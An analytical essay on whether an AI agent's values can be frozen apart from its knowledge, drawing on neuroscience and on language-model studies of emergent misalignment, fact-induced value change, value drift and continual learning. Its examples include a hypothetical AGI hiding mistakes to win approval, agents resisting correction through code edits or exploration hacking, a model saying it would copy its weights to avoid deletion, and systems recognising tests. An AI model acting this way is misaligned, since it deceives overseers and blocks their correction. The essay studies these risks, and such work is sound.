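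An agent's values and knowledge can be separate by one test but not by another. In the mice that learned about odours and rewards, cells that encoded an odour's value were in the same regions as cells that encoded the odour itself, so the two had different parameters but were not in different places. If the woman on Mill Street has her world model in her cortex and her readout in her striatum, the two are in different places, but new knowledge can still change her values. When she learns that a band plays on Fridays, only her cortex changes, but the café's Friday value falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

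Knowledge and values can also change independently when they share parameters. Suppose an agent has two parameters, a = 3 and b = 1, and stores a fact as their sum, 4, and a value as their difference, 2. If learning raises both parameters by 0.5, the fact changes to 5 and the value is still 2. Freezing a alone would not protect the value, because b could still change. The designers would have to restrict how a and b change together, as gradient projection does.

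Many artificial agents use one network to produce the representation for both their world model and their critic. Errors in predicting either events or reward change that network, so a reward can alter what the agent knows and a new fact can alter what it values.

Any useful agent's values depend partly on its knowledge. Once the woman learns that the café is closed on Mondays, a Monday visit should lose its value. The premise requires only that the things she wants for their own sake stay the same while her beliefs about how to get them change. Designers who want stable values can also accept an agent whose values influence what it learns, so the independence needs to hold in only one direction.

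### Separate structures by design

Byrnes's main argument for separation is that people can learn a fact without gaining a desire, as the woman did when she heard that the café closes on Mondays. The rats that chewed the salt lever are also evidence for separation, since they seem to have stored what the lever meant apart from how good salt was.

Programmers decide whether an artificial agent's beliefs and desires get separate structures. The idea that the brain separates them is a hypothesis, and even its supporters expect the two to share a great deal. One of Byrnes's correspondents proposes that the brain's reward-learning circuits build on the concepts in its world model, which would explain how a person can want something as abstract as justice. On that account, the readout w is separate from knowledge but reads a representation φ that consists of knowledge.

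### Predictions multiplied by rewards

In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed a different way to divide a value function, the *successor representation*. As *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* (2019) explains, the learner keeps a table M. Each entry M(s, s′) is the number of times the learner expects to be in situation s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less. It also keeps an estimate R(s′) of the reward in each situation. The value of a situation is then

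V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

where the sum runs over all situations s′, or V = M·R for short. R is a learned estimate here, and the reward function is still the fixed rule that produces the rewards.

With γ = 0.9, the corner of Mill Street leads to one visit to the counter, discounted to 0.9. If a bun is worth 1, the corner is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, as it was for the ordinary critic. If the woman then finds that the new baker's buns are worth only 0.2, she changes one number in R. The corner's value drops to 0.18 before she walks past it again, whereas an ordinary critic would keep it at 0.9 until she did. The learner corrects M when it arrives somewhere it did not expect, and R when the reward differs from its estimate.

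*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people learn this way. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the task. Participants first saw two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a reward. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) gives the rewards as $10 and $1. Participants then saw only the last two pictures of each sequence, with either the two rewards swapped (*reward revaluation*) or the two final pictures swapped, each keeping its own reward (*transition revaluation*). Finally, they chose between the two opening pictures, which they had not seen since the first phase.

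After either change, the sequence that used to pay $10 pays $1, but different learners would notice different changes. The table gives the value each learner would assign to the two opening pictures, ignoring the discount for delay.

| Learner | After the rewards swap | After the final pictures swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stores one value per picture | $10 and $1 | $10 and $1 |
| Successor representation | $1 and $10 | $10 and $1 |
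| Plans with a full world model | $1 and $10 | $1 and $10 |

A learner that uses the successor representation fails the second test because it has corrected M for the middle pictures but not for the opening ones. People adjusted to both changes but did significantly better when the rewards had swapped. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) takes this as evidence that people combine a successor representation with full planning.

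A person who always planned, but learned new rewards faster than new sequences, would show the same pattern. The researchers therefore added a third condition, *policy revaluation*, in which a changed reward meant that people should make a different choice partway through. Someone who planned and learned rewards quickly should have adapted well. People instead did about as badly as when the pictures swapped, as expected if they used a successor representation, because M describes where the old choices led. This is fairly strong evidence that people store predictions and rewards separately, at least over a few minutes in a laboratory. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* notes that nobody yet knows how people acquire the predictions.

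The split lets designers specify exactly what to freeze. They could fix R and let M keep learning, so the agent would always know how to get the same rewards as conditions changed. But the report-writing AGI shows that this offers little protection. Suppose R is 1 for approval and 0 for everything else. When the AGI learns that hiding mistakes wins approval 95% of the time and admitting them 80% of the time, M is updated with those facts. The expected reward is then 0.95 for hiding mistakes and 0.80 for admitting them, so the AGI values hiding them more even though R has not changed. Freezing R would help only if the AGI already wanted something better than approval.

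The successor representation M is not pure knowledge either, because it records where the agent goes under its current behaviour. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) points out that a new reward function R also changes which behaviour is best, and that the successor representation alone is not enough to find the new behaviour. Once the agent acts on the changed R, its old M is out of date.

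### Knowing what is coming and knowing how good it is

Researchers can study brain damage to test whether values and knowledge depend on different parts of the brain. They often use *outcome devaluation*, in which an animal learns that a signal predicts a food, the researchers make the food less attractive, and then they present the signal again without the food.

In 1999 Michela Gallagher, Robert McMahan and Geoffrey Schoenbaum taught rats that a light meant food, then gave them the food followed by an injection that made them ill. Normal rats went to the food cup less when the light next came on. Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex kept going to the cup, although they had learned the signal normally and now avoided eating the food. Monkeys with damage to the amygdala similarly keep choosing objects that stand for a food they have just eaten their fill of.

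The rats with orbitofrontal damage still knew that the light meant food and still disliked the food, but they could no longer combine the two. This suggests that the orbitofrontal cortex connects knowledge and value, and that neither is stored only there.

Researchers disagree about what the rats lost when their orbitofrontal cortex was damaged. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, stress that animals don't need this region for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced directly. They favour the view that it represents the structure of a task, which lets the animal predict outcomes, including how good they are. In that case the damage removed some of the rats' knowledge. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* defends the rival theory that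 the region's neurons hold the values that drive choice. Either loss would make a rat keep going to the food cup after the food had been devalued, so devaluation experiments alone can't show whether the region holds values or predictions.

### Reward signals across the cortex

In 2011 Timothy Vickery, Marvin Chun and Daeyeol Lee scanned people's brains as they played simple games against a computer, and found activity related to winning and losing across most of the cortex. If the brain neatly separated values from knowledge, we might expect it to process reward in only a few specialised regions.

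Earlier studies missed much of the brain's response to wins and losses because they compared each region's average activity after the two outcomes. Vickery and colleagues looked at the pattern within each region. If two neighbouring points have activity (1, 0) after a win and (0, 1) after a loss, the average is 0.5 both times, but the patterns differ. Researchers have since recorded from 4,306 electrodes in the brains of 39 neurosurgical patients and found that expectations affected the response to reward in many regions, including some that receive little dopamine.

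The visual cortex can carry a trace of winning without storing values. Kent Berridge, who studied the salt lever, told the Yale Daily News that some of the signals might come from people thinking about how it feels to win or lose. Reward signals could also help each region learn what matters for its own task. *Cortex-wide response mode of VIP-expressing inhibitory neurons by reward and punishment* followed one type of neuron in dozens of cortical regions while mice learned to tell sounds apart. Early in learning, both reward and punishment activated most of these neurons throughout the cortex. Since they quieten other inhibitory neurons, this activity may make it easier for local circuits to change.

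If reward helps to shape knowledge in the brain, the brain does not separate values from knowledge by using different learning rules. Reward could then change values even if the readout weights w were frozen. Suppose w gives the smell of baking a fixed weight of 0.6, so a bakery with features φ = (1, 0, 0) has a value of 0.6. If reward makes the cortex respond one and a half times as strongly to the smell, the bakery's value rises to 0.9, although w has not changed.

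Dopamine seems to be involved in learning facts as well as values. In rats, the pattern of firing across a small group of dopamine neurons carried information about which event the animal had wrongly predicted, and scans of the human midbrain gave a similar result. Blocking dopamine signals would therefore be a poor way to freeze a brain's values, since it might also interfere with learning facts.

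### Doubts that the brain stores values

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may make many choices without computing values at all. By value they mean an item's worth as a number on a single scale that covers oranges, cars and free time. This is the reward R in reinforcement learning, not the expected total of future rewards, V. But R and V are linked, because an agent that adds up future rewards needs them in a common unit.

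Many rules for choosing don't use such a number. In the *priority heuristic*, people compare options on one feature and go on to the next only if the first doesn't decide between them. For example, someone choosing a flat might take the cheaper one if the rents differ by more than 50, and otherwise take the larger one.

| Flat | Rent | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 500 | 30 m² |
| B | 540 | 40 m² |
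| C | 580 | 50 m² |

Suppose someone choosing between three flats prefers B to A and C to B because each is larger, but prefers A to C because it is cheaper. No assignment of one number to each flat could produce that ranking. People sometimes choose in circles like this, and their preferences also change with how someone asks the question. Hayden and Niv cite the view that people construct a preference when they choose instead of looking it up.

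They also question the neural evidence. Neurons whose activity rises with value may be signalling attention, planned movements or the vigour of a response, which also tend to rise with value. The same doubt applies to the tail of the monkey caudate, which may store gaze habits rather than values.

One alternative view is that animals learn directly what to do. Such a learner might keep only a tendency towards each action, strengthen it when the action turns out well, and never estimate what anything is worth. It would have an actor but no critic, so designers would have no separate values to freeze while its skills kept updating.

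Hayden and Niv's paper is an opinion piece, and they accept that the brain can calculate values when it has to. In Momennejad and colleagues' experiments, people switched preference between pictures they had not seen since the change. They behaved as if they had separate estimates of reward, and a learner with only action tendencies would struggle to do the same. The brain may well use several methods. The main effect on the argument about AGI is to make the brain a weaker precedent, but programmers can still give an agent a critic whether or not the brain has one.

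### Values that steer learning

Values also affect what an animal notices. In 2011 Brian Anderson, Patryk Laurent and Steven Yantis paid people to find circles of certain colours. When they later searched for a shape that differed from the others, those colours distracted them, even though colour was now irrelevant to the task and earned them no money.

An AGI's values influence what it learns, which doesn't directly contradict the premise that its values can be held fixed while its knowledge updates. But what it learns can in turn change what it values. An AGI that wants approval will attend closely to signs of it and hardly look for signs that readers are misinformed. If it notices a sign of approval in 90% of cases and a sign of misinformation in 5%, it is almost certain to have learned about approval after two reports, but has a 36% chance of having seen no sign of misinformation after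 twenty. Its concept of a "pleased reader" will form around approval, and the frozen weight on that concept will then apply to approval, so its early values will have influenced its later ones through its world model.

### Preferences as a kind of prediction

*Active inference*, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory, does not distinguish wanting from expecting. An agent has expectations about what it will sense, and acts to make them come true. A person who expects to be warm but feels cold can put on a coat. The strength of a preference is the logarithm of a probability. If she expects to be warm with probability 0.9 and cold with probability 0.1, she prefers warmth by ln 0.9 − ln 0.1, or about 2.2.

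If ordinary learning could change those expectations, she would lose her preference for warmth after enough days that were half warm and half cold, because both probabilities would be 0.5. People who build such models usually avoid this by fixing the preferred expectations by hand and updating only the expectations about how the world works from experience. So the theory expresses values and knowledge in the same units, but its working models still need separate parameters for them. *Successor Representation Active Inference* (2022) even uses the successor representation so that the agent can adapt immediately when its rewards change.

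### Morality as knowledge of a culture

The reader who told Byrnes that people learn much of their morality from culture thinks this morality enters through the world model and only later becomes something they feel. Utilitarianism is an example. Hardly anyone before the eighteenth century felt that every stranger's suffering counted equally. Some people now feel this strongly because they have met the idea so often that it has spread from their world model into their value function.

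Byrnes agrees that language models absorb culture by prediction, but thinks people absorb it because their innate drives make them want to. For instance, they take up the habits and preferences of people they admire. He also argues that every moral movement draws on some innate feeling, such as compassion, spite or a sense of justice, which would explain why no movement campaigns about whether trees should have an even number of leaves.

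In both accounts, a person first learns about something and later comes to care about it. A frozen critic blocks only the second step. A woman who moves abroad may learn on her first day that people there don't eat in the street, and follow the rule to avoid being stared at. A year later, it may bother her to see someone else eating in the street. Learning the rule changed her world model, and coming to care about it changed her critic. Byrnes describes the same progression in himself. He thinks he first learned through social drives that integrity was useful, and that he now feels some pull towards it even when nobody could catch him out.

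An AGI with a frozen critic would learn every rule of its society without coming to care about any of them for their own sake, unless its designers had frozen a high weight on a concept such as "what this society thinks right". That weight would stay fixed, but the AGI's world model would determine what the concept covered, so its morals would change as it learned new facts about public opinion. The more general the frozen value, the more the agent's conduct depends on what it knows.

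### Values and facts in language models

Language models are the easiest learners to experiment on, but they have no separate critic. One set of weights holds whatever knowledge and values they have. Some of what looks like a value is still fairly easy to find in those weights. For example, one chat model's refusals depended on about 3% of its parameters.

Another approach is to find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a value. Suppose caution corresponds to the direction (1, 0), and the average activity for answers that training rewards minus the average for answers it penalises is (−0.3, 0.5). The dot product is −0.3, so the training should make the model less cautious. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* found that predictions made this way generally agreed with the changes that followed, even for training data on narrow subjects where no change in values was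 obvious beforehand. However, according to an abstract on the website of MATS, a research programme for newcomers to AI safety, most of the predicted change in the values of a model called Olmo came from a lower tendency to refuse, so the method may have been detecting only that.

Training on narrow subjects can also have broad effects. In *emergent misalignment*, developers fine-tune a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code or giving harmful medical advice, and the model then behaves badly on unrelated questions. According to *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, a model trained on insecure code could learn to write flawed programs, or it could learn to be the sort of assistant that would deceive its users. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares models trained on insecure and secure code, and models trained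 on bad and good medical advice, to check that the harmful content is responsible rather than fine-tuning itself.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to try to keep the narrow lesson without the broad damage. They found no strong case of a model that learned the task as well and behaved better elsewhere. The changes that fine-tuning made to each model's internal activity on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the changes on unrelated test prompts, so the narrow lesson seems to have altered something that many kinds of answer share. The damage varied across questions, and the model's activity before fine-tuning partly predicted where it would be worst. A better schedule may still exist, but in these models the narrow lesson was hard to separate from the broad damage.

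In emergent misalignment, developers train a model on bad conduct. Juggins (2026), in *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, tested whether learning a fact alone could change a model's conduct. The invented fact was that a research consortium had concluded in a 2027 report that advanced language models with long-term memory are moral persons. Juggins generated 6,903 documents that treated the report as real, from news articles to patent claims, and trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on them three times over. The model came to believe the report by most measures, even in some tests where another model argued against it.

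Juggins then asked 50 questions about an AI that had stolen from its user's bitcoin wallet and said it deserved the money for degrading, unpaid work. The share of answers that sided with the AI rose from almost zero to 38%. Putting the fact in the prompt, with no training, had an even larger effect.

Longer tests gave mixed results. An automated auditor held about five conversations with the model in each of seven scenarios. When the subject was the welfare of AI systems, the model called itself a moral person, and in one conversation it said it would secretly copy its weights to avoid deletion. It had also applied the fact too widely, since the report covered only certain systems from 2027, not Qwen3. Some of its poor scores on welfare came from arguing that the consortium existed, which the judging model counted as making things up. In five workplace scenarios, such as deciding whether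 to obey an order to shut down, the model behaved much as it had before training. In the last scenario, the trained model had begun inventing the results of its actions, which made the comparison useless.

Juggins asks whether such a model has new values or applies old ones differently. In the notation V = w·φ, both are possible. Suppose the model puts a weight of 10 on the interests of moral persons. Before training, its feature for "moral person" is 0 for an AI, so the AI's interests count for nothing. After training, the feature is 1 and they count for 10, with the weight unchanged. Alternatively, training may have attached a new weight to AI systems directly. Convincing the model that the report was a hoax would help distinguish the two cases, because the sympathy should disappear with the belief if only the feature had changed.

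Facts don't always change a model's behaviour this much. Another study on the MATS website found that statements of fact in the training data changed how models generalised, and that keyword matching could not explain the change. But the effect was small, and grew surprisingly little between models of 330 million and 175 billion parameters. Knowledge can also help a model keep to its values. Researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme trained a model on texts that explained its intended values before training it on examples of good behaviour. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter*, the model then followed those values better in situations its training hadn't covered.

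Like a brain-like learner, these models use learned concepts to decide what a value applies to, so a new fact about who counts as a person should change how either one behaves. The emergent misalignment results carry over less well, because a brain-like AGI with its own critic would not have to store "write bad code" and "deceive users" in the same weights, though both could still rely on a shared representation.

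Fine-tuning on thousands of documents at once also differs from learning one thing after another. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on invented facts and tracked each one as the models learned 20 to 100 more. It leaves open whether facts written into the weights this way can accumulate. A model trained on a bare statement of a fact could mostly only recite it. Training on varied restatements cut the gap between reciting a fact and using it from 27.4 points to 5.4. Juggins's model may have learned its new belief in a similarly shallow way, since it rarely mentioned the report unless the conversation included a cue such as the year 2027. A learner that used its knowledge more fully might also have behaved differently in the workplace scenarios.

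### How much separation each limit needs

The four ways of limiting value learning have different requirements, but none requires values and knowledge to be in different places. Separating them would make values easier to find.

| Limit | Separation it needs | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small α at all times | Different parameters | Knowledge slows down too |
| α = 0 after a certain date | Different parameters, and values that hold when knowledge changes | New facts and new representations keep changing values |
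| α = 0 for some weights | The same, and protected values that are separate from the other values | Other values outweigh or bypass the protected ones |
| α = 0 except under stated conditions | Different learning rules, with a signal that switches off only value learning | The agent stops learning facts as well, or values change at the wrong times |

Slowing value learning is the method least affected by incomplete separation, but even a small amount of value change through the representation limits it. Suppose nine-tenths of the change in an agent's values comes through the readout and one-tenth through the representation. If designers slow the readout's learning a hundredfold, the total rate of change falls to 0.9/100 + 0.1, or about 0.11 of what it was, so values change only about nine times more slowly. Even if the readout stopped learning altogether, values would still change at a tenth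 of their original rate for as long as the agent kept learning.

Protecting a few chosen values requires the most separation, because designers have to separate those values from knowledge and from every other value. Language models give little reason to think that training produces this division by itself. In people, the closest equivalent is the successor representation, which separates the reward of an outcome from the route to it but does not separate one reward from another.

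Conditional learning depends less on where values and knowledge are stored. In Byrnes's account of the brain's detector of people, the pause in learning applies to only one error signal, so a woman thinking about an absent friend can still learn facts about that friend. If reward reaches the whole cortex and helps determine what it learns, as the recordings in mice suggest, a designer who copied the brain would also have to pause reward's effect on the representation. Doing so would show how much of the agent's learning had depended on that effect.

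## Locking in mistakes and blocking corrections

Even if designers could completely separate an agent's values from its knowledge, freezing the values would help only if they were good. This is the third premise of the argument for limits. A learning rate of zero for the values stops every later change to them, including corrections designers would want to make after finding a mistake.

Softer protection has the same drawback. In the earlier example of elastic weight consolidation, a spring held an important parameter at 0.91 while new training pulled it from 1 towards 0. If the parameter stores a mistake and the new training is the developer's correction, 91% of the mistake survives. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026), a study of how language models lose old skills during fine-tuning, warns that methods for retaining behaviour can also preserve undesirable behaviour.

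### Choosing when to stop

Designers can go wrong by letting value learning run too long or by ending it too soon.

| | Over-updating | Under-updating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | Values keep following the reward function | Value learning stops too early |
| Result | The agent exploits the function's flaws | Values are crude, mistaken or out of date |
| Example | The AGI learns to hide mistakes in its reports | An adult mouse keeps a fear it no longer needs |
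| What happens to corrections | More training can still change the values | Training has little or no effect until someone restores learning |

Suppose the report-writing AGI learns the value of honest reports with α = 0.1, so each report closes a tenth of the remaining gap between its estimate and the correct value. Suppose also that with each report, the AGI has a 1% chance of discovering that hiding mistakes wins more approval.

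| Reports before the freeze | Share of the gap closed | Chance it has discovered the exploit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 25 | 93% | 22% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 87% |

Freezing the values earlier leaves them cruder, but waiting makes it more likely that the AGI has already learned to hide mistakes. If a percentage point of either is equally bad, the designers do best to freeze the values after about 25 reports, though both problems would remain. In practice they would not know the 1% figure, which would probably rise as the AGI became more skilled.

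### What the agent learns first

Freezing values early also makes them harder to predict. Suppose designers run 100 copies of the AGI with the same code and reward function. Each copy writes ten honest reports and ten that hide mistakes, works out how often each kind won approval, and then stops learning. If the true approval rate is 80% for honest reports and 95% for reports that hide mistakes, about 76 copies will prefer hiding mistakes, 7 will prefer honesty and 17 will have no preference. If the copies kept learning, they would all come to prefer hiding mistakes.

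The values of an agent that stopped learning early depend on its training environment, on which desires it happened to acquire first, and perhaps even on the random numbers used to start its training. This is *path dependence*, in which the result depends on the order of earlier events and on chance. Byrnes sees a small advantage in letting values follow the reward function all the way, because people can examine the function and work out which strategies it favours, though they can't foresee strategies that depend on technology nobody has invented.

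Byrnes considers this a minor problem compared with concept change, since people can still make some guesses about how such an agent will turn out. He thinks it matters most when the AGI itself decides which values to lock in, and less when designers install a value by hand. Path dependence can be useful, because designers could test the 100 copies and keep an honest one, provided their test can distinguish an honest copy from one that hides its mistakes well.

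### Fears that confirm themselves

A mistaken value can also survive while learning continues, as in the trapped priors behind lasting phobias. A man who fears harmless spiders has no prediction error to learn from, because he feels as much alarm as his brain predicted.

A threshold makes the effect easy to see, although real brains are surely less tidy. Suppose a spider adds 0.4 to the man's predicted alarm and being close to it adds another 0.5, so his predicted alarm at a close spider is 0.9. When the prediction is below 0.6, his brain compares it with what happened, which was nothing, and lowers it. When the prediction is above 0.6, his brain compares it with his own alarm, which is also 0.9, so the prediction stays at 0.9 even after he meets thousands of close spiders.

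A spider in a jar across the room scores only 0.4, so this fear can fade. Once that score has fallen to nearly zero, a close spider scores about 0.5, which is below the threshold, so that fear can fade too. Exposure therapists who start with a distant spider and gradually bring it closer may be using a similar process.

An AGI could trap a value in the same way if its own judgements affected what it learned. For example, if it came to believe that a supervisor was malicious, it might interpret her friendly messages as attempts to manipulate it and become more suspicious with each one.

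### Why an agent may resist changes to its values

Designers who find a mistake may also have to overcome the agent's objections. Byrnes assumes by default that an AGI will want to prevent changes to its desires. He imagines a man who is leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament when someone offers him a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is. The man refuses because he judges the offer by his current desires, and the drug would make him abandon the campaign.

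An AGI with aims for the distant future would judge a correction in the same way. This is an example of *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of very different goals to require the same intermediate steps. An agent that wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep its current goal, and so does one that wants to fill a vault with gold.

People can usually protect their desires only indirectly, as Byrnes does by never smoking. An AGI with access to its own code could also change its learning rates, build a successor that learns by different rules, or add a step that lets it inspect each update to its desires and cancel the ones it dislikes.

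Resistance to value change could protect good values from flaws in the reward function, which the AGI may understand better than its designers did, but it would also protect bad values. In *exploration hacking*, for example, an AI deliberately avoids actions that its training would reward, so the training can't change it.

Byrnes considers resistance a very strong default, but not inevitable. He thinks an AGI needs some desires about the future to be effective, but it may also have other desires that lead it to accept or even seek certain changes. People are often glad that their desires have changed over the decades, and consider themselves older and wiser. Byrnes acknowledges that a cynic would say they are making the best of something they couldn't prevent. This weakens the comparison, because an AGI that could edit its code would have a choice people have never had.

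An AGI might also want to block a change to its values but lack the means. Since it would probably gain those means as it became more capable, designers have their best chance to correct its values early, when they have seen the least of its behavior.

### How values might drift after release

Leaving values open to change is also risky. According to the *alignment drift hypothesis*, a system that starts with good values will end up with bad ones after enough modifications, even if each modification is small. The outcome depends heavily on whether later modifications repair earlier damage.

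Suppose each modification has a 1% chance of spoiling the system's values. If nothing repairs them, the chance that they are spoiled is 63% after 100 modifications and keeps rising towards 100%. If each modification also has a 10% chance of repairing spoiled values, the long-run chance that they are spoiled is only about 9%. Drift is therefore much more dangerous in a system that resists correction, because resistance lowers the chance of repair.

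*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, from a 2026 essay series on language-model agents that keep learning, describes three ways these agents' goals could change after release. The agents have no separate critic, so "values" here means the model's goals and dispositions.

The developer may lose control of what the agent learns from. Before release, the developer can choose training examples carefully. Afterwards, the agent learns from whatever work its users give it, and some of that work rewards bad conduct. People paid by the billable hour, for example, can become less honest about how they spend their time. The essay also cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

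The agent may also change its values by thinking about them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, describes *value systematization*, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Utilitarians, for example, start with ordinary moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about total welfare. The result might be good, such as concern for animals, or terrible, such as a plan to end all suffering by killing everyone.

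The essay suggests several things that could start this process. Two of the agent's values may conflict, such as being helpful and being harmless, or its developers may ask it to reflect. Anthropic, for instance, hopes its model Claude will examine its core values and come to endorse them. A new philosophical conclusion could also start it. Derek Parfit, for example, decided that being the same person over time is only a matter of psychological continuity, and he inferred that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people's.

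Until recently, a language model's conclusions disappeared when the conversation ended, but an agent with lasting memory can keep them. Other researchers doubt that agents will question their highest goals at all, since an agent can think about how to achieve something without asking whether it is worth achieving. The essay concedes that this question is unsettled.

Goals may spread between copies of an agent that share a memory or learn from each other's output. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread, because it gives an agent a reason to pass it on. Adele Lopez has documented an indirect form of this in existing chatbots, where some personas persuaded users to recreate them in other conversations and to post the text that produces them.

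Apart from such cases, the evidence for these three routes is mostly reasoning and analogy with people. But the routes suggest that freezing a model's weights would not be enough, because an agent that writes a new goal into its memory can act on it without any change to its weights. According to the essay, the risks are much more severe if the changes can take an agent arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested, and if people can't read what it has learned.

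### Testing a system that keeps changing

Safety testers usually examine a finished model and assume that users will get the same one. According to the abstract of the 2025 conference talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, many alignment methods rely on a similar assumption.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its tests and then keeps learning from its users. Some users object when it refuses a request and say, usually truthfully, that they are security professionals. If the assistant learns from whether users are satisfied, it will gradually refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it. After six months, the test results no longer describe the system accurately. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that a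 bias developers removed before release could return the same way.

Testing the assistant more often would help, but the tests would become part of its experience. It might learn to recognise them and behave more cautiously when it thought someone was checking.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), accept that nobody can test a system after every change when each user's copy learns separately. They propose that evaluators simulate long periods of use before release to learn what kinds of behaviour a system can develop and how easily an attacker could steer it towards harmful behaviour. After release, monitors would forecast how each copy's behaviour will develop. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that prediction might be impossible for some systems, as it is for physical systems in which tiny differences grow into large ones.

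Simulation can also miss rare results. Suppose ordinary use makes one copy in 1,000 harmful. Evaluators who simulate 100 copies have about a 10% chance of seeing a harmful one, but a million released copies would include about 1,000. Months of real use are hard to imitate too, because each thing an agent remembers depends on what it did earlier.

These difficulties are an argument for fixing the agent's values, since tests of a part that doesn't change stay valid for longer. But new knowledge can change what a fixed value applies to, so evaluators would still have to repeat their tests as the agent learned.

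### Whether to lock in particular values

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes a "value drift dilemma", using the wrongness of torture as his example. If designers don't lock this value in, nobody can work out what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do, they prevent moral progress, just as locking in the common values of 1700 would have locked in the acceptance of slavery. The result is also brittle and may fail when those radical changes come.

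As with value learning in general, Byrnes tentatively prefers to leave values open and trust the AGI's foresight. He examines this idea in a dialogue between an imaginary pessimist and optimist. The pessimist describes an AGI that wants people to feel pleasure and wants to follow social norms. It might unintentionally shift the norms little by little until they allowed it to replace ordinary human life with endless bliss.

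The optimist answers that an AGI that cared about norms would notice this pattern and object to it. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge, whereas a single, very powerful AGI could plan ahead. Byrnes concludes that the failure is possible but avoidable.

The optimist assumes that the AGI will notice the drift while it still dislikes where the drift is leading. But suppose its commitment to present norms starts at 100 and it accepts any change of 1 point or less. After 100 changes its commitment could be 0 without its objecting to any step. The AGI could avoid this by comparing every step with its original values, but it would then have locked those values in itself. Trusting the AGI's foresight therefore depends on the same premise as a freeze, that its values are good when their protection starts, except that the AGI rather than its designers would choose when to start.

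### Whether fixed values can ever be enough

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) combines three problems from philosophy to argue that a fixed specification of human values can't by itself keep a highly capable, autonomous system aligned.

David Hume observed that facts alone don't imply what anyone ought to do. When a person picks one of two chatbot answers, the record of her choice doesn't show whether she acted on principle, acted on a whim, or misunderstood. Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and mercy have no common measure, so no single scale could rank them all correctly. A third problem, which Spizzirri calls the extended frame problem, is that an AI system changes the world in which people defined its values.

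Spizzirri's example is an assistant that learns to get a user's consent before doing anything important. As it becomes part of her life and she grows to trust it, she approves things she would never have approved otherwise. Her consent may no longer show that she chose freely. The specification doesn't distinguish approval from free choice because its designers never had to.

Solutions to one problem tend to run into another. Developers could collect more records of people's choices, but those records reflect conflicting values. They could keep several values separate instead of combining them into one score, but the system still has to weigh them when it acts, and by then its effects on the world may have changed what those values mean.

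Spizzirri argues that the problem begins at "closure", when a specification stops updating in response to what it governs, but accepts fixed specifications for limited tools that people monitor.

One objection is that designers could specify how to settle conflicts between values. Spizzirri replies that these rules are values too, and people disagree about them. Another objection is that objective moral facts might exist for an AI to discover. Spizzirri answers that even then, we would need a way to tell that it had found them.

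The most important objection is that developers can keep updating the values. Spizzirri partly agrees, but argues that periodic retraining only replaces one fixed target with a newer one. Changing a model's weights continuously doesn't help if the training still aims at a fixed target. Spizzirri wants an agent whose values, and the concepts it uses to understand them, develop as it interacts with people, but acknowledges that it is an open question whether anyone can build one.

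The argument shows that known fixes fail, but Spizzirri doesn't claim to have proved that every possible fix will. It also supports open values less than it seems to. An agent with open values would still learn from records of what people do, and would still have to choose between liberty and mercy without a common measure to compare them. Only the extended frame problem gives a clear reason to prefer openness. An open agent also needs some way to tell whether a change in its values is growth or corruption, since the AGI that learned to hide its mistakes also developed its values through dealings with people.

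The argument is weaker against a designer who fixes only a few values. Someone who locks in a ban on torture doesn't have to claim that it captures everything people care about, although the ban's meaning could still shift.

### Updates that people can check and undo

Some designs fall between permanently fixed and fully open values. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that regulators could require developers to keep detailed logs of what a model learns in use, keep the model within a measurable distance of the version they tested, and retest it automatically if it moves further. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes updates that take effect only after a monitor has approved the agent's output. The essay also favours agents that store what they learn as readable text.

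Logs allow people to undo a change, but only after someone notices the problem, and a log of changed weights lists numbers that nobody can easily interpret. If one bad update came before 999 useful ones, restoring the version from before the bad update would also erase the useful ones, unless the developers had kept the value updates separate. Restoring an earlier version wouldn't undo actions the agent has already taken.

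A limit on how far a system's values can move doesn't limit the total change if developers measure from the last approved version. With a limit of 5% and a retest after each move, 20 approvals could take the system 100% away from where it began. Measuring from the original version prevents this, but eventually blocks improvements too.

Alternatively, developers could fix the important values and let authorised people lift the protection to retrain the agent, then restore it afterwards. Several of these people might have to agree first. The experiments with fluoxetine suggest that what an agent learns while its protection is off depends on its experience at the time, so the developers would have to keep it away from its ordinary rewards until the retraining was finished.

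| Design | Good value that learning would corrupt | Bad value already in place | What the design relies on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Values stay open | Lost | Training can correct it | A sound reward function and an agent that accepts correction |
| Values fixed permanently | Kept | Kept | Good values at the start |
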